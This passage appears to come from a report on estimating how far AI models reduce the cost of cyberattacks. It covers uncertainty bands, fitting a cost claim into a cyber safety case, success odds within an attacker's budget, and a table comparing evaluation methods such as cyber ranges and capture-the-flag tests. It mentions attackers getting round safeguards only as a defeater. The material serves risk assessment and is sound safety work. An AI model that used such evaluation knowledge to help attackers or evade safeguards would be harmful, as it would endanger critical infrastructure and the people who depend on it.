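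Wide bands avoid some of the false precision while still giving numbers. For the model with an estimate of 4, a developer could report a 29% chance that R is below 3, a 62% chance that it is between 3 and 10, and a 9% chance that it is above 10. This shows the uncertainty and still lets two evaluators see whether they disagree.

### A cost figure in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Nuclear plants and railways already use them. The template by Goemans and colleagues starts from the claim that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks this claim into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, the developer has to show that the AI model can't help a technically trained non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity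 apprentice could.

The developer chooses test tasks that represent those skills, sets a score that matches the apprentice's unaided performance, and shows that the model scores below it. The template also lists "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence, such as the possibility that evaluators chose tasks on which the model does badly.

A cost figure would fit between the risk model and the tests:

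1. **Main claim:** Selling access to the model creates no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. **Risk model:** One professional with a budget of $10,000 can't use it for a ransomware attack that would otherwise require a syndicate.
3. **Cost claim:** For this attacker, the expected cost per success is about $30,000, with a 90% range of $15,000 to $60,000.
4. **Evidence:** Researchers ran the model many times on a realistic network, counted failures and working time, and compared the results with those of people without AI.
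5. **Defeaters:** The attacker might build a better set-up, find a way round the safeguards or choose a cheaper kind of attack.

An attacker can succeed on a budget well below the expected cost. An expected cost of $30,000 could mean that each attempt costs $1,500 and succeeds 5% of the time. A budget of $10,000 then pays for six attempts, so about 26% of attackers with that budget would succeed at least once, even though the expected cost is three times the budget. To connect the cost claim to the risk model, the developer would therefore need to state the chance of success within the budget as well as the expected cost.

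Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template covers the skill an attacker gains but not increases in the number of attacks. An R for labour could help estimate how many more attacks the same people could attempt. The template also treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that future versions assign probabilities. If an argument depends on four independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is only 66%.

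The template was designed for models that can't carry out serious attacks even without safeguards. A developer can't argue this for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which completed AISI's Zero Energy range. The developer has to argue that the safeguards prevent such attacks, so the cost claim has to use the net cost.

### Quick tests and slower trials

Trials with people measure the effect of AI most directly, but Murray and colleagues point out that they are expensive, apply to one model and quickly go out of date. A developer can't wait for a new trial before every release.

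Quick tests can help decide which models need more attention. The Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with the amount of computing used in training, then comparing the new model with a reference model. If 10 in every 100 models are dangerous, a quick test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would flag nine dangerous models and 18 harmless ones, and miss one dangerous model. Because so many flagged models would be harmless, a flag is a good reason to restrict a model temporarily and test it further, but a weak reason to ban it permanently.

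Researchers can then run slower trials, giving people and models the same tasks, to learn which quick-test scores go with which savings. They have to repeat this when the way people use AI changes, because a relationship measured with chatbots may not hold for agents. Developers can also leave a margin for progress between tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that allows for more frequent tests, or a different alert threshold, if rapid progress makes the existing "safety buffer" inadequate.

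The Frontier Model Forum recommends basing threshold decisions on several kinds of evidence, though it says the right combination remains unclear. The methods should have different weaknesses, since two tests that both leave out defenders can overstate the saving for the same reason. A high cost-reduction factor is enough to justify temporary safeguards while researchers check it, but a low one shouldn't be enough to clear a model, because the testers may have used a poor set-up or too small a budget. In the table below, "too high" and "too low" refer to the estimated saving from AI.

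| Method | What it measures | Likely bias | Speed | Role in a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | What real attackers achieved with AI | Too high when failures are missing; unclear overall | Weeks to months after an attack | Show that something is possible; prompt a review |
| Expert estimates of past attacks | Cost of each stage without AI | Too low if hindsight shrinks the baseline; too high if experts price an unnecessarily costly route | Weeks to months | Choose which abilities to test |
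| Work records and exploit prices | Labour or purchase cost without AI | Too low with old records; too high with brokers' top offers | Fast if records exist | Supply a baseline for a similar target |
| Expert forecasts | Changes in attacks, success rates and harm | Unclear; rare disasters probably count too little | Up to a month or so per scenario | Help decide where to set a threshold |
| Timed trials with people | Difference AI makes to people's success and speed | Too low for newer agents; either way if only finishers count | Months | Calibrate quick tests |
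| Capture-the-flag tests | Separate skills | Too high with leaked solutions or easy set-ups; too low with tight limits | Hours to days | Trigger closer study |
| Cyber ranges | Multi-step attacks by agents | Too high without active defenders; too low with small budgets | Days, once the range exists | Trigger temporary safeguards; support a safety case |
| Running-cost studies | Money spent per success with AI | Too high if they omit staff, servers or failures; too low with wasteful set-ups | Days | Supply the cost with AI, for comparison with a human baseline |
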